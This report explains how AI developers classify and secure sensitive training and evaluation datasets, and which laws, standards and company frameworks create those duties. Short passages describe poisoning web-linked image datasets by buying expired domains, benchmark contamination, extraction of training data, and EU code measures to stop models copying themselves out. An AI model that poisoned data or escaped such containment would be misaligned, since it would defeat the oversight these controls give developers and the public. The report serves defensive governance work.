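# Access-control and data-handling duties for sensitive training and evaluation datasets at AI developers

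## The datasets an AI developer holds and why some are sensitive

Access-control and data-handling duties are rules that determine who may open data, what they may do with it, how long its holder may keep it and who is responsible when something goes wrong. Hospitals, banks and intelligence agencies have worked under such rules for decades. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), such as OpenAI and Anthropic, now hold data that needs them too: the text and images their models learn from, work they commission from experts, their users' conversations, and the tests they use to measure each model. A dataset is sensitive if disclosing it, altering it, losing it or keeping it too long would harm someone or break a duty. Much of what a developer holds is harmless, so any system of duties must first identify which datasets are sensitive.

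### The data behind a model

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts repeatedly to reduce the model's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science, divides the work into stages. First, developers and data workers collect and clean raw material. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and learns broad patterns. In post-training, developers refine it for particular uses by giving it worked examples or by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and they test it between rounds. After release, they continue to collect feedback and adjust the product.

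Developers pre-train models on a training corpus. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Some of the text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of the web, and some from OpenAI's own crawler. The rest includes private datasets from third parties, partners' archives, and synthetic data (examples generated by other AI models). Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists much the same sources, plus physical texts that the company acquired and data from its employees' use of unreleased models.

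Post-training data consists of examples, ratings and practice tasks. Developers commission people to make much of it. OpenAI describes working with experienced professionals to create data that represents real knowledge work, and Anthropic mentions data-labelling services and paid contractors. An item may be an accountant's worked problem with a marking scheme, or a record of which of two answers a rater preferred.

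User conversations are the prompts people type, the files they upload and the answers they get. OpenAI may use conversations from its consumer products to improve its models, depending on each user's settings, and excludes business workspaces by default. According to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, Anthropic's consumer terms since 25 September 2025 allow training on chats unless the user turns the setting off, where earlier terms required the user to turn it on. Even after a user opts out, Anthropic may still process chats it flags for safety review, so some of the most sensitive conversations are probably stored separately.

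Evaluation sets are questions or tasks with known answers or scoring rules, which developers use to measure a model. *AI Data Security* (2025), issued by the US National Security Agency with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, advises dividing data into training, development and evaluation sets that do not overlap. Developers often keep part of an evaluation set, called the held-out set, away from both the model and the people who train it.

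Many people handle this material. Researchers choose and mix the data and read samples of it. Engineers run the crawlers, storage and training jobs. Security staff investigate abuse and break-ins, which sometimes requires reading what users wrote. Outside the company, contract workers at data vendors write tasks and rate answers, and evaluators test models with questions that they or the developer prepared. OpenAI also sends selected portions of user content to service providers for annotation and safety work, so employees of other firms see some conversations.

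Data can also change category after a developer receives it, and its original label may then be wrong. A conversation becomes post-training data when a researcher selects it for that purpose, and a vendor's practice task becomes part of an evaluation set when someone keeps it out of training.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists divide harms to data into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The usual definitions come from *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), published by NIST, the US standards agency. Confidentiality means that only authorised people see the information. Integrity means that nobody has improperly changed or destroyed it. Availability means that the people who need it can reach and use it reliably and in time.

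An annotator who posts a user's conversation online breaks its confidentiality, even though the developer's own copy is intact. A loss of integrity can also be hard to notice. Some large public image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and some of the domains in those addresses have expired over the years. Anyone can buy an expired domain and put a different picture behind the old link. This kind of tampering is known as poisoning. According to the NSA sheet, gaining enough control of a dataset to poison it effectively usually costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one dataset, COYO-700M.

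Data can also become unavailable in this sort of dataset. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examines DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. Users run a script that downloads each image from its original web address. When a site closes, later users can't get its images, so two teams that download the dataset a year apart will not have the same data.

NIST has agencies rate the damage from each kind of loss as low (a limited adverse effect), moderate (a serious one) or high (a severe or catastrophic one). A public benchmark would get no rating for confidentiality and perhaps a moderate one for integrity, since a changed answer key would make every later score unreliable. These ratings measure how bad a loss would be, but who would be harmed, and how, also matters for handling the data.

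### Five grounds of sensitivity

Personal data is information about an identifiable person, who bears the harm if it is misused. That person may never have used the developer's product. Anthropic, for example, draws some of its training data from public websites and has a procedure for requests about personal data in it. Developers should collect less personal data, remove identifying details early, let few people read what remains, and delete it once it has served its purpose. OpenAI uses filters to reduce the personal information in its training data, but with trillions of tokens, a filter that misses even a tiny fraction of names still leaves a great many.

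Trade secrets are commercially useful facts that a company keeps from its rivals, and the law protects them only while the company makes a reasonable effort to keep them secret. They include the mixture of sources in a corpus and the list of skills for which a developer is buying practice tasks. A leak of these facts harms the developer itself, so it has reason to keep them from everyone outside, and companies' public disclosures reflect this. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named specific datasets in the statements they posted under California's training-data law. Their European summaries name Common Crawl but describe their private datasets only in general terms. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which grades these European summaries from A+ to F, gave the one for GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while a summary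 from the developer Pleias earned an A+ on both.

Licensed or copyrighted material is sensitive because of the interests of authors and publishers. Most of it is already on the open web, so restricting access to it protects them very little. They need limits on its use and a record of each item's source and terms. OpenAI's summary describes a crawler that follows site owners' instructions and a filter that excludes sites on a US government list of piracy markets. Partners' private archives also need to be kept secret, because the public cannot read them elsewhere. Rights holders' interests conflict with trade secrecy over how much detail the public summaries should give. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summaries exist partly to help copyright holders exercise their rights. A summary that describes sources only by type does little to help them. The *International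 AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that companies sometimes need to withhold details to protect trade secrets, but adds that low transparency makes independent study harder. Developers gain the most from secrecy, and they also decide how much of it is necessary.

Dangerous or illegal content can harm strangers. Developers need to remove illegal images, and OpenAI lists keyword rules, automated classifiers and hash-matching among its methods. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files, so staff don't have to look at it. Lawful but dangerous material is harder to handle because scientists need it. The best evidence that such data affects what models can do comes from biology. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that ESM3, a model that generates proteins, did noticeably worse on virus-related tests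 after its developers left viral proteins out of training. Evo 2, a model of genomes, did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans after a similar exclusion. Some of the same researchers then trained Evo 2 further on human-infecting viruses, and it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. Controls on such data therefore have to cover who may train a model on it as well as who may read it.

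Some evaluation datasets are sensitive because a test loses its value once its questions are seen. A leak harms no one's privacy or property, but it can make the score unreliable for everyone who uses it to decide whether a model is capable or safe. The same problem arises if the questions get into training data, because the model can then score well just from having seen them (contamination). Staff therefore have to keep the questions out of training data, record who has seen them, and write new ones after an exposure. Encryption protects against theft but not against a colleague pasting the test set into the training corpus.

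### Classification in four levels

Classification means sorting data into levels by the harm that misuse would do and giving each level one set of handling rules. An engineer who knows a file's level then knows how to handle it without reassessing the file. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's note on the NSA guidance, calls classification a common security technique.

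Many companies sort their data into four sensitivity levels. The names vary, and no law fixes them. One workable version uses NIST's three degrees of harm and adds a lower level for harmless data.

| Level | Harm from disclosure | Who may open it | Main handling rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | None | Anyone | Keep a verified copy and a note of its source |
| Internal | Limited | Any employee with a work reason | No posting outside the company |
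| Confidential | Serious | A named group whose present work requires it | Encryption, logs of every access, written terms before a vendor gets a copy, a deletion date |
| Restricted | Severe or catastrophic | Individuals with approval for a stated task | Isolated computers, no downloads, a check on everything that leaves |

If a dataset is sensitive for several reasons, it takes the highest level that any of them gives. A mixed dataset takes the level of its most sensitive item until someone splits it. The table sorts datasets only by confidentiality because that determines who may open them. Integrity and availability need separate ratings.

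A classification scheme can also address a single reason for sensitivity. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for pathogen data, based on what a model could learn from it. BDL-0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. BDL-1 covers data that would teach a model the general make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. BDL-2 covers data on traits such as host range in virus families that could cause pandemics among animals. BDL-3 covers data on transmissibility, virulence and immune evasion in families likely to infect humans, and BDL-4 covers data on variants that surpass known natural strains in those traits. Controls tighten with each level, from managed access with logs at BDL-1, through accredited identity and approval of each use, to pre-screening at BDL-4.

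The proposal also has a weakness common to all classifications, which is that it depends on the judgement of whoever applies it. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older US research policy for making scientists judge whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", but use the same words to define their own tiers. They call the tiers preliminary and want an expert board to replace the wording with lists of virus families, data types and quantities. Until then, two careful people could put the same dataset in different tiers.

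### Five datasets classified

Confidential is a better classification than Internal for a web scrape of several billion pages collected by the developer's crawler, even though no single page is secret. The pages contain personal data in bulk, much of the text belongs to other people, and rivals could learn from the choice of sites how the developer builds its corpus. Before filtering, the scrape may also contain illegal images, so the raw copy belongs in separate storage that only the filtering team can open. Whatever the filter catches becomes Restricted until staff have reported or destroyed it. The scrape should also have a high integrity rating, because planting material on the web costs little.

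Patient notes are Restricted because they concern people's health, and a leaked diagnosis cannot be made private again. Removing names helps, but a rare disease, a town and a date of birth may together still identify one patient. Health researchers have a well-tested method for such data, the trusted research environment, in which approved users submit code to run on the data and only checked results leave. OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States both work this way. Bloomfield and colleagues, who recommend the method for pathogen data, concede that its track record does not include large-scale AI training, which needs far more computing power than these services were built to supply.

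Suppose next that a vendor delivers 5,000 tasks written by lawyers and engineers, with model answers. These are Confidential. The contents would harm nobody, but the developer paid for an advantage that it would lose if a rival obtained the same tasks, and the contract probably limits who may use them. If the evaluation team holds back 500 as a test, those 500 move up to Restricted, although their text is unchanged, because even the researchers who train the model should not see them.

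A set of virology questions has no single sensitivity level, so the developer should split it first. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models refuse hazardous biology questions, recommends three groups: content that developers should remove from pre-training data and refuse to everyone except researchers who check the filtering, content that verified scientists may have under their institutions' oversight, and content that should be free to all. Questions about select agents, the pathogens and toxins under special US control, can stay closed even to verified scientists. These recommendations are about a model's answers, but they carry over to the dataset. Content that everyone should be refused would be Restricted, content that verified scientists may see would be Confidential, and the rest would be Public unless the developer is using it as a secret test. The answer key deserves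 more care than the questions, since a question may only name a problem that its answer solves. *BioTIER* also cautions that systems for verifying users through their institutions exist in neighbouring fields, but nobody has deployed them systematically for AI biosecurity.

A public benchmark is the simplest dataset to classify. Its level is Public because anyone can download it. It is also easy to mishandle, because a researcher who treats it like any other public text will let it into the training corpus and ruin it as a measure of model performance. It needs a tag marking it for exclusion from training, and a fingerprinted copy so that staff can check whether they are scoring against the original version.

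### Outputs at the level of their inputs

AI systems also produce data. The NSA sheet advises that a system's output should generally have the same classification as its input data, and that organisations should not create a separate set of guardrails for it. Davis Wright Tremaine interprets this as a single classification level for all of a system's inputs and outputs.

The rule is sensible in daily use. If an employee asks a model to summarize Restricted patient notes, the summary is Restricted too, whether or not it contains a name. Otherwise, people could get around the restrictions on data by having a model rewrite it. Taken literally, though, the rule also covers harmless results, such as a count of how many notes mention diabetes. Trusted research environments handle this with output checks, in which a person reviews totals and averages before they are released. The words "in general"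 in the rule leave room for such a procedure.

If training counts as a use, the model's weights take the level of the most sensitive dataset in the training corpus, and so does every answer the model gives. GPT-6 Astra was trained on private third-party datasets and consumers' conversations, so on this reading it would be at least Confidential, and OpenAI could not sell its answers to the public. Developers instead guard the weights closely and treat the answers as fit for release, on the theory that filtering and the mixture of sources leave little of any single document in what the model produces. The theory is only partly reliable, because models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data, and the NSA sheet warns that attackers can extract sensitive training information indirectly.

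The agencies probably had the narrower meaning in mind. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* lists the sheet's audience as defence contractors, owners of national security systems, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, most of whom run AI systems that somebody else trained. The wider reading is still useful where the hazard is high enough. Bloomfield and colleagues would bar researchers from taking the raw weights out of a secure environment when a model has learned from high-hazard pathogen data, which amounts to giving the model the same sensitivity level as its inputs. They also foresee safety evaluations before any model leaves, so testing could justify a lower level. A reasonable middle course for a developer is to start the model at the level of its most sensitive input and lower it only on evidence about the model's outputs.

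The same rule can also set the level too low. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of threats and safeguards, describes tests in which ESM3 reconstructed known hazardous proteins from partial prompts in a large fraction of attempts, although its developers had removed biosafety-relevant sequences from the training data. Every input could have been classified as Public and the output as Restricted. Synthetic data can pose the same problem. When a developer has one model write thousands of chemistry problems to train the next, someone has to read a sample before assuming that the problems are as harmless as the prompt.

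### Public pages in bulk, and benchmarks with secret answers

The web scrape was classified as Confidential, although every page in it was public, because collecting the pages changes what a reader can do with them. Someone with the whole collection can search billions of pages at once, or connect a name on one site with a photograph on another. The collection also preserves pages that their authors have since taken down. The case against this classification is strong, since anyone can visit the pages, Common Crawl gives its archive away, and keeping a copy secret does not protect a person whose address is already online. The collection adds little exposure for a page that already ranks high in a search engine, but a lot for an obscure or deleted page. Nobody can separate the two kinds across billions of items, so Confidential is the safer default.

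CommonPool's users fetch each picture from its source, so someone who deletes a photograph also keeps it from everyone who downloads the set afterwards, though not from those who already have a copy. This is good for privacy, but it also means that links can stop working and that strangers can buy expired domains and replace the pictures. The NSA sheet recommends storing a fingerprint with each link so that users can discard anything that has changed. This catches replaced pictures but does not restore missing ones. A central archive would solve both problems, but it would also keep deleted photographs permanently.

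A developer that screens its web scrape for weapons instructions ends up with a collection of rejected pages. Each page is still on the open web, but the collection is sensitive because it would save a malicious reader the work of finding them. The developer should either classify the collection as Restricted or delete it once the filter's makers have finished checking their work.

Some benchmarks publish their questions but keep the answers secret. The answer key is Restricted and the questions are Public, and a file that joins them is Restricted. This lets anyone inspect the questions for fairness while the organiser alone does the scoring. The protection is limited because anyone with enough expertise can work out the answers. A developer could pay specialists to solve the published questions and then train on the solutions without ever seeing the key. Readers who post their own solutions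 online unintentionally cause the same problem once a crawler collects them. How long the key is worth restricting therefore depends on how hard the questions are and how many people are trying them. Once good solutions are in circulation, the organiser gains nothing by guarding the key and needs new questions.

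## Laws, standards, contracts and company promises that create the duties

When a developer labels patient notes "Restricted", it tells its staff how to handle them. The duty behind the label determines whether anyone else can hold the company to it. A duty has four parts: who owes it, to whom, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach.

A law imposes duties on everyone it covers, whether they agree or not. Regulators and courts check compliance, and a breach can lead to a fine or a claim for damages. A certifiable standard is a list of requirements that a company chooses to adopt. An independent auditor checks whether the company meets them, and a company that fails the audit loses its certificate. A contract binds only the parties who signed it. The customer can inspect as far as the terms allow, and can claim damages or end the contract after a breach. The people whose data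 is involved have seldom signed, so they usually can't enforce it.

When a company makes a voluntary promise to the public, often only the company checks whether it keeps the promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The developer xAI committed to sharing its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Outsiders could notice the omission, but the promise gave them no way to make xAI publish the card.

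Customers and regulators can give voluntary commitments force. A bank may refuse to buy from a supplier that lacks a security certificate. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, so a company that misleads users about how it handles their conversations risks enforcement action.

### Privacy and trade-secret law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) creates the best-enforced duty to secure datasets, but only for personal data. Article 32 applies both to the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and to the processor, which handles it on the controller's behalf. Both must take security measures that suit the risk. The article's examples include encryption, replacing names with codes, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular testing. It doesn't prescribe a cipher or limit how many people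 may read a file, because suitable measures depend on the state of the art, the cost and the likely harm.

National data-protection authorities check compliance. A breach of Article 32 of the GDPR can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and people who suffer harm can claim compensation. The controller must report a personal-data breach to the authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Because Article 32 is so flexible, a developer may only find out after a leak whether the regulator thinks its measures were good enough.

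The GDPR generally forbids the use of special categories of personal data, such as health, ethnic origin and religion. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, when they need this data to find and correct bias. They may use it only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must limit access to authorised people with a duty of confidentiality, document that access, restrict reuse, and keep the data from other parties. They must also delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first. These conditions resemble the handling rules for a Restricted dataset, but they apply only to this use and don't cover a chatbot's general training corpus.

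Trade-secret law lets the holder of a secret sue people who steal it. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information only if the holder has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, and the EU's 2016 directive has a similar test. Neither law lists the measures. Courts usually look at whether the company limited access, marked the material as confidential and had recipients sign confidentiality agreements. A developer that let every contractor download its full set of commissioned tasks would have a weak case against a contractor who sold them.

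This is a strong incentive, but it isn't a duty in the sense defined above, because nobody can sue a company for being careless with its own secrets. It also applies only to data that is worth money because rivals lack it. A held-out evaluation set probably qualifies, but weapons instructions filtered out of a web scrape probably don't, since the developer has no commercial use for them.

### General security standards

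ISO/IEC 27001 is the best-known security standard that companies can be certified against. It requires an information security management system, meaning a documented cycle in which the company assesses its risks, chooses controls, checks whether they work and corrects them. An annex lists 93 controls, including classification, access rights, supplier agreements and deletion, and the company can omit a control if it records why. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to managing AI. Its annex covers how an organisation acquires data, checks its quality and records its provenance (where it came from and what has happened to it).

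The company also decides which parts of its business the certified system covers. A certificate for a customer-facing product may leave out the storage where researchers keep the training corpus, so a customer who cares about that corpus has to read the scope statement.

NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls, including logging, wiping old drives, and least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. US federal agencies must use the catalogue, and it applies to private companies mainly through government contracts. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 is voluntary and less specific. It lists outcomes, such as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of stored data, and lets each organisation decide how to achieve them.

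NIST wrote both documents for computer systems in general and is now adapting them to AI. For SP 800-53, it is preparing overlays, which are sets of controls adjusted to one kind of system. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026, the overlays will address components that include training and test data. NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the project's title that month to comply with a 29 September executive order that requires agencies to use the new term.

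One of the five proposed overlays is for developers. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a mapping from SP 800-53 to two earlier publications, one on secure software practices for generative AI and one, still a draft, on managing misuse risk. That would give developers a checklist tied to controls that auditors already know. NIST aimed to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. A year later, the project page listed a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI (systems that forecast outcomes, such as credit risk), but the developer overlay was still only a proposal.

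The adaptation of the Cybersecurity Framework to AI is also unfinished. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* as a preliminary draft in December 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, the draft's "Secure" part concerns organisations that integrate AI into their own operations, such as a power grid that uses it to balance loads. A company that trains frontier models can borrow from this guidance, but has different data to protect.

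### Guidance on AI data

The NSA sheet, the source of the rule that outputs take the level of their inputs, deals with data more fully than any of NIST's AI drafts. It sets out ten practices:

1. Use reliable sources and record the origin of data in a signed log that allows additions but no edits.
2. Compare digital fingerprints to confirm that data hasn't changed in storage or transit.
3. Sign datasets digitally, and have anyone who revises one sign the revision.
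4. Process data on trusted infrastructure that isolates sensitive operations.
5. Classify data and control access according to its class.
6. Encrypt data in storage, in transit and during processing.
7. Store it on devices whose encryption modules meet a US federal standard, FIPS 140-3.
8. Where practical, use techniques that protect privacy, such as replacing real personal details with realistic false ones.
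9. Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.
10. Repeat the risk assessment as threats change.

The first three practices are mainly about integrity. Only the fifth deals directly with who may open a file, and it lets each organisation set the levels.

The agencies wrote the sheet mainly for organisations that use AI, but much of it applies to developers too. It states, for example, that organisations should handle user feedback that goes into a model as securely as training data. For a developer that trains on millions of conversations, this would mean protecting the selected chats as well as the finished corpus. The agencies don't check whether anyone follows the sheet, and ignoring it carries no penalty of its own.

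The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is aimed at both developers and users. Developers and others in the supply chain "shall protect sensitive data, such as training or test data, against unauthorised access". Developers must have a dedicated development environment with least-privilege access, and may keep training data that isn't based on public sources only there and in the training environment. They must also keep an inventory of their assets and document how they obtained training data from public sources. For that public data, they should record at least the web address and time of collection, so that they can check their copy if someone later reports poisoning. The code also gives tasks to data custodians, who control data permissions.

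The code is voluntary, although it uses "shall" to mark its requirements. The UK government planned to submit it to ETSI, a European standards body, as the basis for a global standard. The code doesn't cover academics who build AI systems purely for research, so a university team could hold the same dangerous dataset as a company and not be covered.

### The EU code's security appendix

The EU's code for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but the European Commission and the EU's AI Board have confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Developers that don't sign must show compliance by other means. The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta isn't on the list, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

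SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* says the AI Office can enforce the underlying AI Act rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, suggests that the code's safety chapter may also shape expectations outside Europe.

The Safety and Security chapter applies to the most advanced models. Its signatories must specify in a security goal which attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders and outside groups roughly equivalent to ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Appendix 4 lists measures under five headings.

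- General security covers strong passwords, multi-factor authentication, email filtering, rules on removable media and software updates.
- Protection of unreleased model parameters (the weights) requires a registry of every device and location that stores them. It also requires alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, encryption of at least 256-bit strength, and restricted entry to data centres.
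- Control of interfaces to those parameters requires explicit authorisation for each person and program, a check at least every six months, and limits on how fast data can leave.
- Measures against insiders include background checks on people who may gain access to unreleased parameters, staff training, isolation of models so that they can't copy themselves out, and checks of training data for tampering.
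- Assurance covers outside security reviews, simulated attacks, integrity tests of staff and monitoring for intrusions.

Two of the five headings cover only weights, and the background checks depend on access to weights. Only the tampering check specifically concerns a dataset, and it is meant to prevent sabotage of training. The appendix does not require a developer to register or encrypt copies of its training corpus, or to authorise each person who reads them, though the general measures do protect data held on the company network. Signatories may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, so even the protection of weights can vary.

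The chapter also gives filtering training data as an example of a safety measure. Signatories can use precautions such as keeping test data out of training to get valid results. Evaluation teams must receive relevant training data and test sets where appropriate, and outside evaluators need their own security protocols.

The code's security commitment also ends too early to protect data. It applies until the developer makes the weights public or securely deletes them, and it exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Public weights don't need protection from theft, but the data used to train them may still be secret. A company that publishes the weights of a model trained partly on private conversations would have no further security duties for that model under the code, although the conversations would be as sensitive as before.

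### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, but the law has no equivalent requirement for training or evaluation data. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. This makes voluntary promises in the framework enforceable, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. It would be hard to prove in court that a company had broken a vague promise.

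The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 also protected models, requiring large developers to describe cybersecurity protections for their frontier models. Mondaq's legal briefing *March 2026* (2026) says the governor signed the act on 19 December 2025. It adds that President Trump's executive order of that month, which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, does not itself cancel any of them.

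California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to disclose a summary of their training datasets, including the sources and whether the data contain personal information. Under this law, OpenAI and Anthropic posted the statements that Goodwin found so unspecific. The law doesn't require developers to restrict access to the data, so a developer that lets every employee copy a corpus could still comply by publishing an adequate summary of it.

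### What developers promise in their frameworks

Companies began publishing safety frameworks before any state required them. Developers promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and twelve had published one when Stelling and colleagues, most of them from the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed the frameworks in December 2025. The researchers used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance, and each group counts for a quarter of the total. The researchers scored each company on each criterion from 0%, if the framework didn't mention the matter, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything for consistency.

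Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, an Emirati company, with 24%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would reach 54%. Wording such as "may consider", which leaves the company free to do nothing, earned lower marks.

The containment scores, which cover controls to prevent a model's theft or escape, are the most relevant to data security. Amazon scored 74% for nearly three pages of detail, including the AES-256 cipher, which is the industry standard according to the NSA sheet. Microsoft scored 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, and Meta 10%, while xAI and Naver, a South Korean company, scored 0%. Anthropic's measures cover six areas, including offices, workforce, supply chain and compartmentalisation. Such measures would probably also protect datasets if the company applied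 them to the systems that hold the data.

G42 comes closest to promising to protect data. At one capability level, its framework aims to make it highly unlikely that a malicious person or organisation could obtain the weights "or access sensitive data". The researchers gave G42 90% for its qualitative security thresholds, the highest score in that category. They disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so the score deserves some caution.

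The study scores the commitments in the frameworks, and the researchers warn that a company may do more or less than it writes down. The scores for Anthropic predate the February 2026 version of its policy. Even a perfect containment score would show mainly that a company had promised to guard its models well. A developer could have excellent rules for user conversations in its privacy programme, and they would not raise that score.

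### The duties side by side

| Source of the duty | Who owes it | To whom | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 32 | Controllers and processors of personal data | The people the data describes | National data-protection authorities | Fines and compensation |
| Trade-secret law | No one; secrecy is a condition of protection | No one | A court, after a theft | The holder loses its claim |
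| ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | Companies that choose certification | Customers, in practice | An independent auditor | Loss of the certificate |
| NIST SP 800-53 | US federal agencies, and suppliers by contract | The government | Assessors | Loss of approval to run a system, or of a contract |
| Cybersecurity Framework, NSA sheet, UK code | No one, unless a contract adopts them | No one | The organisation itself | Nothing directly |
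| EU general-purpose AI code | Signatories with the most advanced models | The public, through the AI Office | The AI Office | Loss of a simple way to show compliance; possible fines under the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | The public | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Company frameworks | The company that publishes one | The public | The company, and outside readers | Criticism, unless a law adds a penalty |

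### Do the rules guard weights and neglect data?

Critics can make this complaint about frontier-AI rules, and it combines several claims. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Rules written for frontier AI require developers to protect model weights from theft.
2. Those rules don't require similar protection for training and evaluation data.
3. No other enforceable rule requires it either.
4. Developers can therefore leave sensitive datasets poorly guarded without breaking any rule.

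SB 53 names model weights, and the EU code gives them two headings of their own. Legislators worried about catastrophes have good reason to start with weights, because a thief with a frontier model's weights can run it almost at once, while a thief with the training corpus still needs the computing power and expertise to train a model on it.

That reason is weaker for small, specialised datasets, such as the viral sequences that improved Evo 2's predictions. Someone who can download a capable model and steal the right dataset may not need to steal any weights. The focus on weights therefore makes sense for a corpus of trillions of tokens, but much less for a few gigabytes of hazardous biological data.

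Frontier rules largely don't protect datasets the way they protect model weights. The AI Act requires security for the model and its physical infrastructure, so the drafters of the EU code arguably had little basis for separate data rules. The code's general measures still protect some data, because a company that monitors its whole network and keeps intruders out protects the datasets on that network along with the weights. But they don't protect data held elsewhere. A contract worker who writes evaluation questions at home has no access to weights, so the code doesn't require a background check, and the files may sit on a vendor's server that the developer doesn't monitor.

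The argument as stated fails because it claims that no other rule applies. Suppose a contractor with legitimate access copies three files to a personal computer: conversations from European users, commissioned legal tasks, and virology questions with answers that would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

Ordinary law protects the copied conversations more strictly than any frontier-AI rule does. The GDPR applies in full, so the developer probably has 72 hours to report the breach, and the regulator can ask why one contractor could copy so many chats. If the conversations came from a business customer, that customer may also be able to claim damages under its contract.

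The developer owns the legal tasks, and it can sue the contractor if the developer took reasonable measures to keep them secret. If the developer was careless, it loses the case and perhaps its advantage over competitors, but it has wronged nobody unless a contract with the vendor or the people who wrote the tasks required secrecy. The law leaves protecting the tasks mostly to the developer's self-interest, which is reasonable because the developer bears most of the loss.

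The virology file is the hard case. It contains no personal data, so the GDPR doesn't apply. Trade-secret law may let the developer sue over the theft, but doesn't require it to prevent one. SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it secures its model weights, but no weights were taken. The EU code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days if their model's involvement led to it, but someone copied this file to a memory stick without a model's help. Export rules might apply to some of the technical content, especially if the contractor is abroad. Otherwise the duty comes from the developer's own policies and contracts, though the people at risk are not parties to them.

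The argument therefore holds for a narrower class of data than its conclusion claims. Privacy law protects personal data, and contracts and commercial interest protect most licensed and commissioned material. The neglected datasets are those whose leak would mainly harm outsiders, such as dangerous biological data. Held-out evaluation sets are also neglected, though to a lesser degree. Their owners have some reason to keep them secret, but a leak also harms the regulators and customers who rely on the scores. Only the EU code addresses that harm, by treating the exclusion of test data from training as part of a valid evaluation.

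Closing the gap wouldn't require a new body of law. The EU code already makes signatories keep a registry of every copy of their weights and review access every six months. Extending both requirements to a short list of high-hazard datasets would probably cost little, because the companies have to build those systems anyway. Deciding which datasets go on the list would be harder. Bloomfield and colleagues' biosecurity levels are the most developed proposal for biology, but a regulator would need firmer definitions of the levels before imposing fines.

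## Data owners, stewards and custodians

Article 32 of the GDPR makes a company responsible for securing users' conversations, but someone inside the company has to decide whether a particular researcher may read them, and someone has to change the storage permissions. Organisations that handle sensitive data usually divide this work among four roles. The owner decides who may see a dataset and what they may do with it, and is accountable for both decisions. The steward maintains the dataset's meaning, quality and records on the owner's behalf. The custodian stores and protects it under the owner's rules. The user works with it for a purpose the owner has allowed.

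### What the standards mean by these words

NIST's glossary defines an *information owner* as an official with "statutory or operational authority for specified information" who is responsible for establishing the controls on it, from collection to disposal. An owner therefore needs authority as well as responsibility. An engineer whose manager asks her to look after a dataset isn't its owner in this sense if she can't refuse a director's request for a copy.

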